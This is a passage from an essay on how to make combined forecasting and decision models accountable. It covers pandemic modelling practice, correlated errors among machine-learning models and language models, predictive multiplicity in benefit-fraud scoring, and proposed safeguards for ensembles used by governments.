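Many countries had too few modellers to choose between methods. Hadley, Rich and colleagues interviewed 27 modellers, advisers and officials from 13 countries and territories for *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (2025). In South Africa, small teams divided the questions among themselves because they had too few people to examine one question with several models. In South Korea, separate teams sent their reports to the government, where non-modellers combined them.

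The researchers asked about the biggest mistake in using models, and one of the 20 answers they list was relying on a single model or failing to bring several together. This one answer does not show how common that view was. Other answers described mistakes that combining models would not prevent, such as using worst-case scenarios to justify measures in public and leaving out social and economic effects.

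According to the interviews, SPI-M-O's secretariat agreed the headings of its slides with officials in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The headings had to convey the implications to a policymaker who read nothing else. This is a good way to reach busy people, but a minister may never learn of a disagreement between models if the headings leave it out. Whoever writes the headings should therefore count as one of the people who combined the models.

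### Machine learning and language models as members

Ensembles have included machine-learning models since 2020. One of the models in Shea and colleagues' exercise was a neural network, and a deep-learning model in the Forecast Hub had 25 per cent less error than the baseline when forecasting deaths. These models were useful to their ensembles partly because they differed from the other models.

This advantage may shrink if many teams start from the same model. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* (Lau, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) proposes training one large model on many past epidemics and having local teams adapt it with a little of their own data. An early version was trained on 17 diseases. Such a model could help countries with few modellers, but the paper warns that even models with a good record can make wrong predictions with high confidence in new settings. If ten teams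 adapted the same model, their results would contain many of the same errors, even though an average of them would appear to combine ten independent forecasts.

Language models can also share errors. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues combined forecasts from 12 models on 31 yes-or-no questions, and the combined forecasts were about as accurate as those of a crowd of 925 people. But the models leaned towards "yes", although the true answers were almost evenly split, and averaging could not remove this shared bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

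Later models are much more accurate, but that doesn't make their remaining errors independent. An authority that uses several models should measure how often they fail on the same cases. Running one model ten times shows only how much that model's answers vary.

### Decisions about individuals

Two fraud models can be equally accurate but disagree about individual families' benefit claims. If each is right about 900 of 1,000 claims, and they make their 100 errors on different claims, they disagree about 200 families. The benefits office can't use accuracy to choose between them, but its choice determines which families it investigates.

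Models with nearly the same accuracy can make different predictions about the same person, which Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun named predictive multiplicity in 2020. In a well-known dataset on American defendants, they found that switching from the best model to one only 1 per cent less accurate could change the prediction for more than 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent, the prediction depended on which of these models was chosen. Predictions about these people therefore depend partly on decisions unrelated to them, such as which model an engineer happened to keep.

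If every office uses the same model, they can all make the same error about the same person. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision becomes a serious moral problem when it shuts someone out of many opportunities at once, though it may not be wrong in itself. Suppose five offices each use a model that wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest people. If they share one model and the same data, one honest person in ten is flagged by all five. With independent models, only one in 100,000 is flagged by all five, but 41 per cent are flagged at least once. The total number of wrong flags is the same, but independent models spread them over more people, which helps when a single refusal is bearable and repeated refusals are not.

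Averaging several models makes the result depend less on any one of them, and it need not take away a person's right to reasons. If each model is a scorecard, the average is also a scorecard. Its weight for indicator j is Σ w_i b_ij, where w_i is model i's share of the average and b_ij is the indicator's weight in that model. With more complicated models, the office can still tell the family how changing one fact would have altered the combined score, a type of explanation the EU's highest court suggested in the Austrian credit case. Explaining only one model would be misleading, because the others may have flagged the family for different reasons.

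An average score doesn't show how much the models disagreed. An average of 0.30 can mean that all five models gave 0.30, or that two gave 0.75 and three gave zero. If an office intends to investigate a family that some of the models would have cleared, it should tell the family that the models disagreed. The family could cite the disagreement in an appeal, which would give the reviewer a reason to look at the case again.

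The office can also have the system abstain. In 2022 Emily Black, Klas Leino and Matt Fredrikson proposed "selective ensembles", which make a prediction only when enough of their models agree. A person then decides the remaining cases and can give her own reasons. In Britain the family would rely on its ordinary rights to an explanation and an appeal, and it should also be able to learn that the models disagreed.

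Abstaining can harm some groups more than others. Models are likely to disagree more about people who are rare in the training data, such as families with unusual work patterns, and these families would wait longer if the reviewers were busy. The office should compare abstention rates and waiting times across groups. It should also keep paying benefits during the wait, since uncertainty in its models is not evidence against the family.

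### Whether everyone can disown the result

Critics can fairly say that an ensemble worsens the problem of many hands. A modeller can say that her own model gave a different figure, the person who combined the models can say that he only averaged them, and the minister can say that she followed the consensus, and all three may be telling the truth.

Officials who consult several models can see disagreements they would miss with only one. In Utah, four groups were modelling the epidemic in 2020, and their results often conflicted, leaving officials unsure about their options. According to *Coordinated Strategy for a Model-Based Decision Support Tool for Coronavirus Disease*, state officials and other partners received all four projections in one chart. If the state had used only one group, its officials might have felt more certain, but they would have known less about how much the projections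 varied.

Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) argue in *The use of multiple models within an organisation* that inconsistent models can improve a decision if everyone can see the data, assumptions and uncertainty behind them. The decision may suffer if people treat the models as equivalent without realising that they differ. The critics are therefore right about an ensemble that reaches the minister as one number. But if she has seen the separate results, she can't plausibly say that nobody warned her, and a parliament can ask why she relied on some models rather than others.

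### Rules for an accountable ensemble

An authority can combine five safeguards, each of which covers a gap left by the others.

| Safeguard | What a court or parliament could find out | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner of the combination | Who chose the members and the weights | The owner takes the blame for faults inside a member model |
| A fixed rule, published beforehand | Whether anyone changed the weights after seeing the results | The rule does not suit a new situation |
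| A record of each member's version and output | Which model was wrong, and whether leaving it out would have changed the decision | The record does not explain why the model was wrong |
| Reported dissent | Whether anyone warned the official | So many minor objections appear that nobody notices the serious one |
| A duty on the official to see the spread | What the official knew when deciding | The official looks at the chart without understanding it |

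The owner of the ensemble should be a modeller who has no model in it, because it is hard to weigh one's own work fairly. She proposes the rule for combining the models, and the commissioner signs it before anyone runs them. Each team still answers for its own model, while the owner answers for choosing and combining them. She also has to check what the models have in common, as a steering group does for a large model with many users. Choosing the models by open competition would make it harder to exclude awkward views. The pandemic inquiry recommended open recruitment of experts to SAGE, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025).

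A fixed rule is the best protection against someone choosing the weights to fit a decision, but it can't anticipate everything. If a new variant makes half the models obsolete, the owner should be able to depart from the rule, as long as she publishes the result under both the old and new rules and signs a statement of her reasons.

Software can keep most of the record. *DataStorm-EM* (Azad, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that stores the model, settings, input data and output of every simulation, and links each run to the earlier runs that supplied its data. An investigator could follow these links to trace a faulty figure in a projection back to its source. Academic teams would have to submit a version number with every result, which is little work compared with running the model.

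Officials will stop reading dissent if there is too much of it, so the owner could be required to report only disagreements that would change the decision if the dissenters were right. In March 2020, that would have included an estimate that cases were doubling every three days, but not a dispute over the second decimal place of R.

The duty to see the spread is the easiest to meet, because it requires only a few more lines on the page that the official already reads. In the hospital example, the page would give the combined figure of 34 per cent and the separate results of 2, 30 and 70. It would also show that two of the three results are above the ministry's threshold, and that the decision would change if the lowest model had more than 52 per cent of the weight. The minister could then ask the modeller behind the 2 per cent what the other two had missed.
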